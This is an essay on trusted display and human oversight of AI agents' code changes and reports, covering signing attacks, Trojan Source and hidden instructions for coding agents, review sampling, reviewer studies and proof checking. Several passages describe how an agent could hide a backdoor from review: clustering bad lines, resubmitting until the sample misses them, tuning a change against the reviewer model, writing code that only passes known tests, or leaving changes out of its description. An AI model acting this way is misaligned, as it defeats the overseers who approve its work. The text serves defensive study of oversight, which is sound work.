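The digest should also cover the version of the program that the change applies to, because the same 2,000 lines can behave differently in another version. Git, the version control tool most programmers use, already identifies each version by a digest that depends on all its files.

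Displaying the text is harder than binding it, since everything the viewer needs to draw 40 pages becomes part of the trusted computing base. Reading the report on the laptop and having a hardware wallet show only the digest would be simpler, but it is blind signing, because the laptop can send the wallet the digest of a different report.

Estonians have made hundreds of millions of electronic signatures with their ID cards. According to *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, when they sign through a browser, the service provider supplies only a digest, and signers can't check which document it belongs to.

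A digest on a small screen helps if a trusted person or machine has already checked the full text. For example, a colleague might read the change in a trusted viewer and sign its digest, or a separate server might test the change and sign the result. The wallet can then verify the signature and confirm that it belongs to the change awaiting approval. The programmer hasn't read the change herself, so she relies on her colleague's judgement or the server's tests.

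### Documents that change after signing

In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the goal "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) in work on legally binding signatures for European projects. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object that the phrase can't be literally true, because a signer never sees the bits she signs, only one of the possible ways to represent them.

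Dartmouth College planned to use digital signatures on expense forms. *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan, 2002) reports a search at the college for documents that could change their appearance without invalidating the signature. An employee could submit a form that shows small expenses to the manager who signs it and large ones to the clerk who pays them. The manager's signature would still be valid because both people open the same file.

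Such a file contains instructions whose output depends on something outside the file, such as the date, the reader's computer, an action like moving the mouse, or a remote file that the attacker controls. Kain and colleagues made a Word document that read "I did not have" until the 15th of the month and "I did have" from the 16th. If the document loads a picture from a website, the attacker can wait until the victim has signed to choose the false text.

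Signing programs that ignored the document's format accepted these files. One program built into Microsoft Office accepted them too, because it checked the signature as the document opened, just before the content changed. A few products resisted most of the attacks. The results stopped Dartmouth from introducing a system that Kain and colleagues called fatally flawed.

A document without instructions can still mislead if it relies on the reader's fonts. A font supplies the picture for each character, so a different font can change the amount a reader sees without altering the file. In 2002, Jøsang and colleagues showed that substituting fonts could give one document different meanings on different computers, as Alsaid and Mitchell report in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*. SchrodinText had the same weakness.

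Alsaid and Mitchell reviewed the remedies. A signing program can remove everything active from a document, but it would have to understand every format, and some documents are useless without their active parts. It can also convert the document to a picture, show the picture to the signer and sign that. This works for any format, but the file is larger and harder to edit or reuse. A picture would suit a finished report with charts, but not source code, because the compiler that turns the code into a runnable program can't use a picture.

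Alsaid and Mitchell proposed asking the program that created the document for a version without active content. They also described how an attacker could defeat this by renaming a Word file to look like plain text, which the signing program would treat as having nothing to remove. They therefore recommended signing the file's name as well. No such scheme helps if malware changes the document after the signer has viewed it, so the trusted viewer has to keep its own copy and compute the digest from that.

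The standard for signing XML documents says that a signature should also cover any outside material that affects what the reader sees. A similar problem arises in code when a change loads a library by name. Unless the change also includes the library's digest, whoever controls the library can alter the program's behaviour after the programmer has approved the change.

The plainest formats are the safest. *Robust WYSIWYS* (Jøsang and Alfayyadh, 2008) describes a method that applies directly only to ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Anything more elaborate needs a precisely defined layout language. Richer formats continued to cause problems. *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues, 2019) showed how to spoof signatures on PDF files and proposed one standard procedure for checking them. *Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues,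 2021) examined certified PDFs, whose format allows some changes after signing.

### Characters that reviewers can't see

Source code is plain text, so it should be easier to display faithfully than a Word document. But most modern code uses Unicode, a standard with more than 143,000 characters, some of them invisible. In 2021, Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, warned software makers that an attacker could use these characters to show a reviewer one program and give the compiler another. They describe three classes of deception:

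| Class | What the reviewer sees | What the computer processes |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered text | code that makes sense | the same characters in a different order |
| Invisible characters | nothing, or blank space | extra characters |
| Look-alikes | a familiar name or address | a different one |

Reordering works because Unicode has invisible characters that switch the direction of writing, which people need when they mix English with Hebrew or Arabic. Compilers generally accept these characters inside comments, the notes programmers write for one another. An attacker can use them to make a comment look like code, or code look like part of a comment. In one example, a function appears to take 50 from Alice's balance of 100, but an instruction disguised as part of a comment stops the function early, so the balance stays at 100.

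Boucher and Anderson made reordering work in all 12 languages they tried, including Solidity, a language for Ethereum contracts. Binding does not prevent this, because the reviewer and the compiler have the same bytes and therefore the same digest. The reviewer sees the text in a different order from the one in the file.

Nine of the 19 software suppliers they contacted committed to a fix. The Rust compiler now rejects reordering characters, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, warns about their misuse. Java's developers considered it a problem for code editors to solve. Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, and the code-hosting site GitLab now mark reordering characters and possible look-alikes. In *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021), GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, announced a banner on files with reordered text.

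Before the disclosure, GitHub searched more than a billion saved changes for the pattern and found 7,444 matches. Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8 percent of these to be false positives. The rest used related techniques, not always maliciously.

These defences left gaps. curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) describes a test of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. A contributor, James Fuller, replaced one letter of a web address with a look-alike in a large proposed clean-up. No reviewer or automated check caught it. GitHub's comparison page marks such a line as changed, but the old and new letters look the same. curl's developers responded by adding an automatic check that rejects characters outside ASCII unless they are in listed files or on a short approved list.

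GitHub (2025) added a warning about hidden text, noting that AI in particular may interpret such text differently from how it looks. An attacker can hide instructions for a coding agent in a file that looks harmless to a human reader. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that the same deception can lead someone to approve a different command from the one shown in an agent's prompt.

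In March 2026, attackers put code that looks like blank space into at least 151 GitHub repositories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code*. They hid it among small, ordinary-looking changes that matched each project's style. The security firm Aikido suspects that language models wrote these changes, because tailoring them to 151 projects by hand would have been too much work.

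curl's rule is a good basis for a trusted viewer, which could refuse every character outside a short list or spell it out. ASCII has look-alikes too. In 2000, fraudsters registered paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the last letter of "paypal". The viewer therefore needs its own font, in which all permitted characters look different. It should also wrap long lines, so that nothing disappears off the edge. Two different texts should never look the same, a property that Kodathala and colleagues tested for on their approval cards.

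### Comparing part of a code

Suppose the programmer wants to compare a digest from a trusted machine with the one on her wallet. A SHA-256 digest usually appears as 64 characters, and she may check only a few. Naor, Rotem and Segev studied this habit in *The Security of Lazy Users in Out-of-Band Authentication* (2018).

Naor and colleagues looked at messaging apps that ask two people to compare a code, for instance by reading it aloud, to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. WhatsApp's code has 60 digits and joins a 30-digit fingerprint of one person's key to a 30-digit fingerprint of the other's. If the two people compare only the first half, an attacker can replace the key behind the second half and always succeed. Naor and colleagues call this weakness "over-locality", meaning that different parts of the message affect different parts of the code.

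An ordinary digest doesn't have this weakness, because every position depends on the whole text. But comparing only a few characters is still unsafe. Let $I$ be the set of positions that someone reads and $|I|$ the number of bits in it. An attacker can keep making trivial changes to his false text until its digest matches at those positions. With $T$ attempts, his chance of success is roughly $T \times 2^{-|I|}$, as long as this is well below 1. Eight characters of a SHA-256 digest contain 32 bits, so he needs about four billion attempts, which a modern graphics card can make in seconds.

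A protocol that Serge Vaudenay published in 2005 prevents this search:

1. The sender sends the message and a commitment to the message and a random number $r_S$. A commitment is like a sealed envelope, in that the receiver can't see the number yet and the sender can't change it.
2. The receiver replies with another random number, $r_R$.
3. The sender opens the commitment.
4. Both sides combine the two numbers bit by bit into a code, and the people compare as much of it as they like.

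An attacker who wants to substitute a false message has to commit to it before he knows the receiver's number, so he can't try variations until the codes match. The commitment must also be of a kind that he can't turn into a related one for his own message. Naor and colleagues prove that his chance of success is then at most

$$2^{-|I|}$$

plus a negligible amount, whichever positions the people choose. Ten bits leave him a chance of 1 in 1,024, and twenty bits about one in a million. They also prove that no protocol with a binary code can do noticeably better. This bound applies to protocols designed for it and not to every code that people compare.

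One proposed defense against attackers with unlimited computing power is to run a suitable protocol many times in parallel on the same message. Each run produces one symbol of the code, so every symbol depends on the whole message. Each symbol that people compare halves the attacker's chance of success. The 256 possible symbols could be emoji.

### Reading part of a text

A person who compares twenty bits of such a code learns something about the whole text, because a change anywhere in the text would probably alter those bits. Reading twenty lines of prose or of a program tells her almost nothing about the other lines, because one line can change without affecting the rest. An agent could add a harmful instruction at line 1,437, for example, and line 3 would stay the same.

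She can still read a random sample. Suppose a text has $n$ lines, of which $b$ are bad, and a trusted device picks $s$ different lines at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad line is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-b}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{n}\right)^b.$$

The fraction is the number of samples that avoid every bad line, divided by the number of all possible samples. For a change of 2,000 lines, this gives:

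| Bad lines | Chance of finding at least one in 200 lines | Lines to read for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,900 |
| 5 | 41% | about 900 |
| 20 | 88% | about 280 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that she recognises a bad line whenever she reads one.

Sampling works well for faults that recur. If an agent has invented a tenth of the 200 references in a report, checking 20 at random will expose at least one invented reference about nine times in ten. Sampling works badly for a single backdoor, because the reader has to read nearly everything to have a good chance of finding it.

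Single lines are also hard to judge out of context, so she would probably read ten random blocks of 20 lines instead. This makes little difference if the 20 bad lines are scattered, but if they are all in one block, her chance of finding any falls from 88 percent to 10 percent. An attacker would therefore gain by keeping the harmful code together, which is also the natural way to write it.

A reviewer could read every line that handles money or passwords and sample the rest. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but an agent that knows the rule can put its bad line in the part she only samples.

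Sampling can also expose repeated bad behavior. If an agent puts one bad line into every change and a reviewer samples a tenth of each change, she has a 65 percent chance of catching the agent within ten changes. By then she may have merged several of the bad lines.

### Fixing the text before choosing the sample

All these figures assume that the agent can't predict the sample. If the agent can still change the text after learning which 200 lines she will read, it can put the bad line among the other 1,800, and she has no chance of finding it. The trusted device must therefore receive the text, or a commitment to it, before picking the lines.

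A hardware wallet too small to hold 2,000 lines can use a tree of digests, which Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s. The host computes the digest of each line, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until only one is left. The wallet stores this last digest and then picks which lines to check. With each line the wallet requests, the host must also send 11 other digests, so that the wallet can recompute the last one. If the host has altered the line, the result doesn't match the stored digest. The repository later computes the tree from the full text and accepts the text only if the last digest is the one the wallet signed. The signature then also covers 1,800 lines that no trusted screen has shown.

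The agent must also be unable to resubmit a change unnoticed. If a change contains 20 bad lines, a sample of 200 lines misses them all 12 percent of the time. If the agent can withdraw the change whenever the sample includes a bad line and submit it again, it has a 72 percent chance of getting a sample with no bad lines within ten attempts. The device should therefore show her every sample it has drawn, including those for withdrawn changes.

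The device has to choose the sample at random after the text is fixed, just as the receiver's number in Vaudenay's protocol comes after the sender's commitment. Computing the sample from the text's digest would save a step, but the agent could then try variations of the text in private until the sample missed every bad line, which would take about eight attempts on average. Comparing only part of an ordinary digest fails for the same reason.

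Designers of electronic voting use the same order. In random partial checking, which Markus Jakobsson, Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed in 2002, servers shuffle encrypted votes to hide who cast them. Each server commits to its shuffle before it is told which half of the links between incoming and outgoing votes it must reveal. In the ballot challenge, which Josh Benaloh proposed in 2006, a voting machine encrypts a ballot and prints a commitment to the result before the voter tells it whether she will cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the machine must reveal how it encrypted her choice, so she can check the encryption on another computer. The challenged ballot doesn't count, and she fills in a new one.

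Sampling works better for elections than for code, because changing an election's result usually requires altering many votes, while a backdoor may need only one line. Under random partial checking, a server that replaces one vote goes undetected half the time, but a server that replaces 20 votes goes undetected only about once in a million times.

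## Human review of AI-written reports and code changes

Even if a trusted viewer shows a programmer all 2,000 lines of an agent's change exactly as the repository will store them, the safety of the merge still depends on how many defects she notices. Experiments with human reviewers suggest that she will miss a large share of them.

### How many defects reviewers find

In the online experiment *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed a 160-line change that let people register on a website. The experimenters had planted two well-known vulnerabilities in it. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, a hash function that attackers can break.

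| Instructions | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak digest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The checklists made no significant difference, but the instruction to look for security problems did. The groups had similar experience, so many people who weren't given the instruction could probably have found the flaws if they had looked. One developer who missed the weak digest method said he would expect someone else to do a separate security assessment. A reviewer can remind herself to look for security flaws, but an agent's change may also contain wrong calculations or lose data, and she can't concentrate on all of these at once.

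Reviewers miss ordinary bugs too. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 250 lines across five short files. One planted bug denied customers at membership level 2 a discount specified for them in a comment just above the code. The other doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. About half of the participants missed each bug, and 30 found neither.

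Reviewers find more defects when they read more slowly. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs. They recommend reviewing at most 200 lines an hour, a rate at which reviewers caught more than half of the defects in code. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects older figures, including one set of inspections that found errors in 3.7 percent of lines at 150 lines an hour and in 0.8 percent at 750. People may read simple code faster, which could explain part of that drop, but Kemerer and Paulk still found an effect of speed after accounting for developers' ability.

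At 200 lines an hour, the agent's change takes ten hours to read, which is too long for one sitting. A 2006 study of 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco, summarised on CM Crossroads, recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes and reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time. The company that sold Cisco its review software ran the study. Google's guidance, quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), is that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large.

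Splitting a change into parts may not be enough to help reviewers find more defects. In an experiment with 28 developers (*The effects of change decomposition on code review*, 2018), those who reviewed a change in smaller, coherent parts reported fewer false problems but found no more real defects than those who reviewed it whole.

### What happens to agents' changes in practice

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 196,212 changes by 802 developers to study a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes each engineer merged, with the help of AI. By April 2026, about 90 percent of new changes were labeled as written by AI. The number of changes had tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

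| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the company had used trusted displays, reviewers who approved without comment would have produced signatures as valid as those of reviewers who read for an hour first.

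The AI-written changes were larger than the others, with a median of 66 lines against 41. They took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge, even after He and colleagues accounted for size, author and month. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But people only reverse changes when they notice a problem, so the reversal rate would not reflect well-hidden defects.

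*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern at 224 other organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for the rest.

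Maintainers of public projects have been more selective. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier studies in which they accepted agents' changes less often than people's, and large changes less often than small ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes 2.2 percent of rejections to agents working on the wrong problem or making changes the project didn't want. In one case the code was technically correct but didn't address the performance bottleneck, a problem that a reviewer can't discover by reading only the changed lines.

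Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified the faulty output when the defect caused a visible failure, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

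### Checking the claims in a report

Much less research covers people checking long AI-written reports. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many said they check AI output, for instance by comparing it with other websites. People may check less than they say, since most participants in the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues missed what their compromised agent had done.

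The expert checks in *EduPanel* (2026) are closer to report review. Experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos after the experimenters had replaced some of the judgements with wrong ones. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct judgements. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were off by two points on the rating scale and 55 percent of those off by four.

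Checking a research report means comparing each claim with its source. At five minutes a source, a report with 200 references would take almost 17 hours to check. Readers may come across the worst errors sooner. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who began to verify AI output after a model cited an article that did not exist. It is harder to notice when a real article doesn't support the claim, because the link works and the title fits.

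### File order and rare errors

Fregnan and colleagues also tested whether a bug's position in a change matters. Half of their participants saw the file with the discount bug first and the file with the shipping bug last, and the others saw these two files swapped.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
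| Doubled shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them thought the position of the bugs had made no difference.

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so Fregnan and colleagues could move a bug to the end just by renaming its file. An agent can do the same. A trusted viewer could prevent this by locking the text before choosing a random file order. With two reviewers, it could reverse the order for the second. If the two worked independently and one saw the discount bug first while the other saw it last, the rates above would give a 75 percent chance that at least one found it, compared with 59 percent if both saw it last.

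File order seems to have only a small effect in real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 changes and found that developers later fixed bugs in 56.7 percent of the files shown first and 61.5 percent of those shown thirtieth. The size of a change affected attention more clearly, as each additional file lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7 percent. Shuffling also separates related files. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, only a tenth of 1,355 developers thought alphabetical order was best, but many wanted related files side by side.

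People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners. Planted errors are far more common in most review experiments than hidden backdoors are in real code, so the results of those experiments are probably optimistic.

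Adding reviewers doesn't always solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who label data also missed more targets as these became rarer. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced the misses, but not in a condition where a tenth of the items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. The arithmetic of majority votes explains why. If each of three reviewers independently misses a defect with probability 0.6, a majority misses it with probability

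$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648.$$

If a single objection stops the change, the defect gets through only when all three miss it, which has a probability of $0.6^3$, or about 22 percent. This rule also causes more false alarms.

### Planted errors with feedback

Airports counter the effect of rare targets by planting test items. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

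A trusted viewer could do something similar with the agent's change:

1. It stores the original text and computes its digest.
2. It plants ten known defects in the copy that it shows the programmer.
3. When she has finished, it tells her which of them she missed and shows her the original version of every line it had altered.
4. She decides whether to approve the original, and her device signs the original's digest.

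If the programmer caught six of the ten planted defects, she probably caught about 60 percent of the real defects that are equally hard to find. A backdoor that an agent deliberately hid may be much harder to find. The display also temporarily loses fidelity, because it shows her lines that the repository will never contain. She has to trust the viewer to undo every alteration, and the code that plants and removes defects becomes part of the trusted computing base.

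Experiments on code showed the effects of file order and security instructions. The evidence for planted items with feedback comes from studies using pictures and luggage. Applying that method to code and reports is still a proposal, as is shuffling the files.

### Summaries by the agent that did the work

A programmer who is short of time may read the agent's description of a change and only skim the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 changes by five agents in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. An automatic score flagged a strong mismatch in 1.7 percent of them. The figure is rough because, in a sample the researchers checked by hand, the score missed nearly half of the mismatches and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms.

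They also sorted 432 mismatched descriptions by type. In 45 percent, the agent claimed a change it had not made, which a reviewer can discover by looking for the change. In 22 percent, the agent left out significant changes. Omissions are more dangerous because the description gives the reviewer no hint of where to look.

Maintainers accepted 28 percent of the changes with a strong mismatch and 80 percent of the others, so they may have noticed the problem. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their code. Both sets of results describe agents doing ordinary work. An agent trying to hide a line of code could accurately describe everything else in the change.

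Readers can seldom work out what an agent has omitted from its report. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares agents' progress reports with what the agents had done, and classifies 241 of 286 omissions as facts that readers could not have inferred from the report.

The Cisco study is also relevant to summaries. In about 15 percent of its reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. Either the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had led reviewers to check only what they mentioned. After reading 300 of these reviews, the researchers favoured the first explanation. That gives little reason to rely on an untrusted agent's notes, because the agent can write them without correcting anything.

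Trusted code can produce a plainer summary from the change itself, as it does for an approval card. It can list the changed files, the new libraries and every line that opens a network connection or handles a password. The summary shows the programmer where to start reading, but not whether the code is correct.

### Another model as reviewer

A model that didn't write the change can read all 2,000 lines in minutes. It can also look at material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One reviewer model opened the raw code behind a paper and reported an error that would make the paper's core data wrong if real. The scientist who assessed this review thought a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

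In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93, so using several different models helps a lot. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up across models, and someone would have to check them.

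People seem better than AI reviewers at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covers reviews of the instruction files developers write to tell coding agents how to work on a project. These files are mostly prose, so they resemble reports more than code. About a quarter of the human comments concerned missing content, compared with 5 percent of the AI comments. When three AI reviewers got the same changes and the full repositories, the best raised only 3.9 percent of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The scoring was strict and gave no credit for other valid concerns, so this figure measures how much the AI reviews differed from the human ones, not their quality.

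Running the same AI reviewer again may not catch a bug it missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a function that used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised concerns about whether the data was sorted but declared the function correct. On other functions, detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model family and how much specialist knowledge the bug required. The agent may also have access to the model that will review its work, which would let it privately revise a harmful change until the model accepts it.

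Models can also be biased towards their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent's approval of its own report is therefore weak evidence that the report is good. For code, it is less clear how much better an independent model's review would be than self-review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes an experiment in which the same model, a related model and an independent one would look for planted defects in realistic changes.

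A reviewer model's verdict can also be less useful than its comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Haiku, a Claude 5.5 model, accepted 28 wrong changes at one setting, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. Haiku may have judged that the task didn't require the behaviour in question. A programmer who saw only "approved" on her trusted display would have missed these comments.

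Reading AI review comments takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in late 2024 in which reviewers who saw AI-suggested corrections took 5.5 percent longer, because they felt responsible for checking the suggestions too. Many developers ignore AI comments. According to *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), 60 percent of valid comments by people led to code changes, but only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of valid AI comments did, depending on the tool.

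### Proofs that a small program can check

For some mathematical work, a person can skip most of the text without relying on anyone's judgement of it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which settled a question from the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a language and program for checking proofs.

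The theorem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the permanent is $ad + bc$. (The better-known determinant is $ad - bc$.) For $n$ rows and columns, it is

$$\text{per}(X) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} x_{i,\sigma(i)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs through all the ways of choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column. Let $L(n)$ be the smallest number of additions and multiplications that can compute it. The theorem is that no constant $c$ satisfies $L(n) \le n^c + c$ for every $n$, so the work grows faster than any polynomial. For the determinant, such a constant exists.

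Checking a proof of this kind goes as follows:

1. The AI writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language.
2. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
3. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.
4. The mathematician reads the theorem and its definitions, and asks Lean for a list of every unproved assumption that the proof relies on.

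The AI doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the kernel rejects a proof with a false step no matter who wrote it. The trusted computing base consists of the kernel, the computer it runs on, and whatever shows the mathematician the theorem. The kernel also has to accept the whole proof. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who thought he had solved a major problem because Lean accepted most of his proof and marked only a few errors.

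Step 4 is still a review, but a much shorter one. Suppose the AI's definition of a computation accidentally allowed additions but no multiplications. Additions alone can't produce a product such as $ad$, so the theorem would be true and easy to prove, and the kernel would accept it. Only someone who read the definition would realise that the theorem had nothing to do with VP and VNP.

### When the screen shows the wrong theorem

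The kernel checks a formula in the computer's memory, while the mathematician reads a printed version of it. If the two differ, she may believe the kernel has verified something it has not. This is the same trusted-display problem, with the prover's formula-printing code in the role of the card reader's screen.

Freek Wiedijk named the problem "Pollack-inconsistency" in 2012, after the computer scientist Randy Pollack. Wiedijk's test, as Kubota quotes it on the mailing list of the prover Isabelle, is whether a system can correctly read back the formulas it has printed. Suppose an agent defines a very small class of problems and gives it a name that appears on the screen as "VP", like the real class. It then proves a trivial theorem about the small class, which is printed as "VP ≠ VNP". If someone feeds this text back into the prover, the prover parses "VP" as the real class and produces a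 different formula, so it fails the test. Wiedijk found such failures in several widely used provers and suggested a small change to their printing code to prevent them.

A prover that correctly reads back every formula it prints can still mislead its user. Mark Adams considered a prover that prints "true" for false and "false" for true, and makes the same swap when it reads. It recovers every formula correctly, but its user sees the opposite of what it has proved. Adams therefore also required faithfulness, meaning that the printed text must represent the formula as it really is. Kubota wants both properties in provers that face a malicious user, but expects that only less interactive systems can achieve them.

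The mathematician can avoid much of this by typing the theorem's statement and definitions herself, on a machine that the agent can't alter. The kernel on that machine then checks whether the agent's proof establishes exactly that statement. The German Sm@rt TAN-plus reader similarly protects bank customers by having them enter the payment instead of comparing it. Typing the statement herself works well for a famous problem, whose statement mathematicians agreed on decades ago.

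### Specifications and tests for code

A program can have a theorem too. Its statement is a specification, which describes in precise terms what the program must do. Suppose the agent has written a function that moves an amount $x$ from one account to another. If $b$ stands for the balances before the transfer and $b'$ for those after it, a specification might require

$$b'(\text{payer}) = b(\text{payer}) - x \quad \text{and} \quad b'(\text{payee}) = b(\text{payee}) + x.$$

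A proof checker could confirm that the function always meets these two conditions, however long its code is. But the function could meet them and also add 10,000 euros to Mallory's account, so the specification needs a third condition, that all other balances stay the same. Even then, it allows the function to write the customer's password to a log, as the program in *Less is More* did. Instead of looking for bad lines, the programmer now has to notice missing conditions. The specification is usually much shorter than the code, but the agent may have written both.

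The method saves the most reading when a change should not alter the program's behaviour, for instance when the agent has only made the program faster. The specification is then that the new version must give the same results as the old one, and a proof of this could spare the programmer from reading nearly all of the 2,000 lines. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that such changes are unusual. Repairing a broken proof leaves the theorem unchanged, but many changes to ordinary software also change what the software should do, so the programmer would have to review a new specification each time.

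Tests take less work and are far more common. A test checks one case, for example that a transfer of 100 euros to Alice raises her balance by 100 euros. If a trusted machine runs the tests, the agent can't lie about the results. But the tests prove nothing about amounts they don't use, and an agent that knows the tests can write code that works only for them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines AI repairs that passed their tests but left the program insecure. Some agents omitted a protection or made it too weak, and others introduced a new flaw.

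Dissanayake and colleagues found that failed tests do at least get people's attention. The programmer could therefore write a few tests for the cases she cares about most and hide them from the agent until it has submitted its change.

### Why most reports have nothing to prove

Trusted code can check parts of a report automatically, such as whether a quotation appears word for word in the source, whether a column of figures adds up and whether a cited article exists. In a report with 200 references, this would catch invented articles and altered quotations without a person having to read anything.

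The main claims of most reports can't be checked mechanically, as quotations and figures can. "The evidence for clear signing is weak" depends on which studies count as evidence and how much weight each deserves, and neither has a formal definition. A writer could replace the sentence with a precise one, such as "two of the five trials found an effect", but the reader would still need to know whether those five were all the relevant trials. If the agent left out a sixth, the quotations would still match their sources and the figures would still add up. The reader would notice the omission only if she searched the literature herself or already knew about the missing trial.
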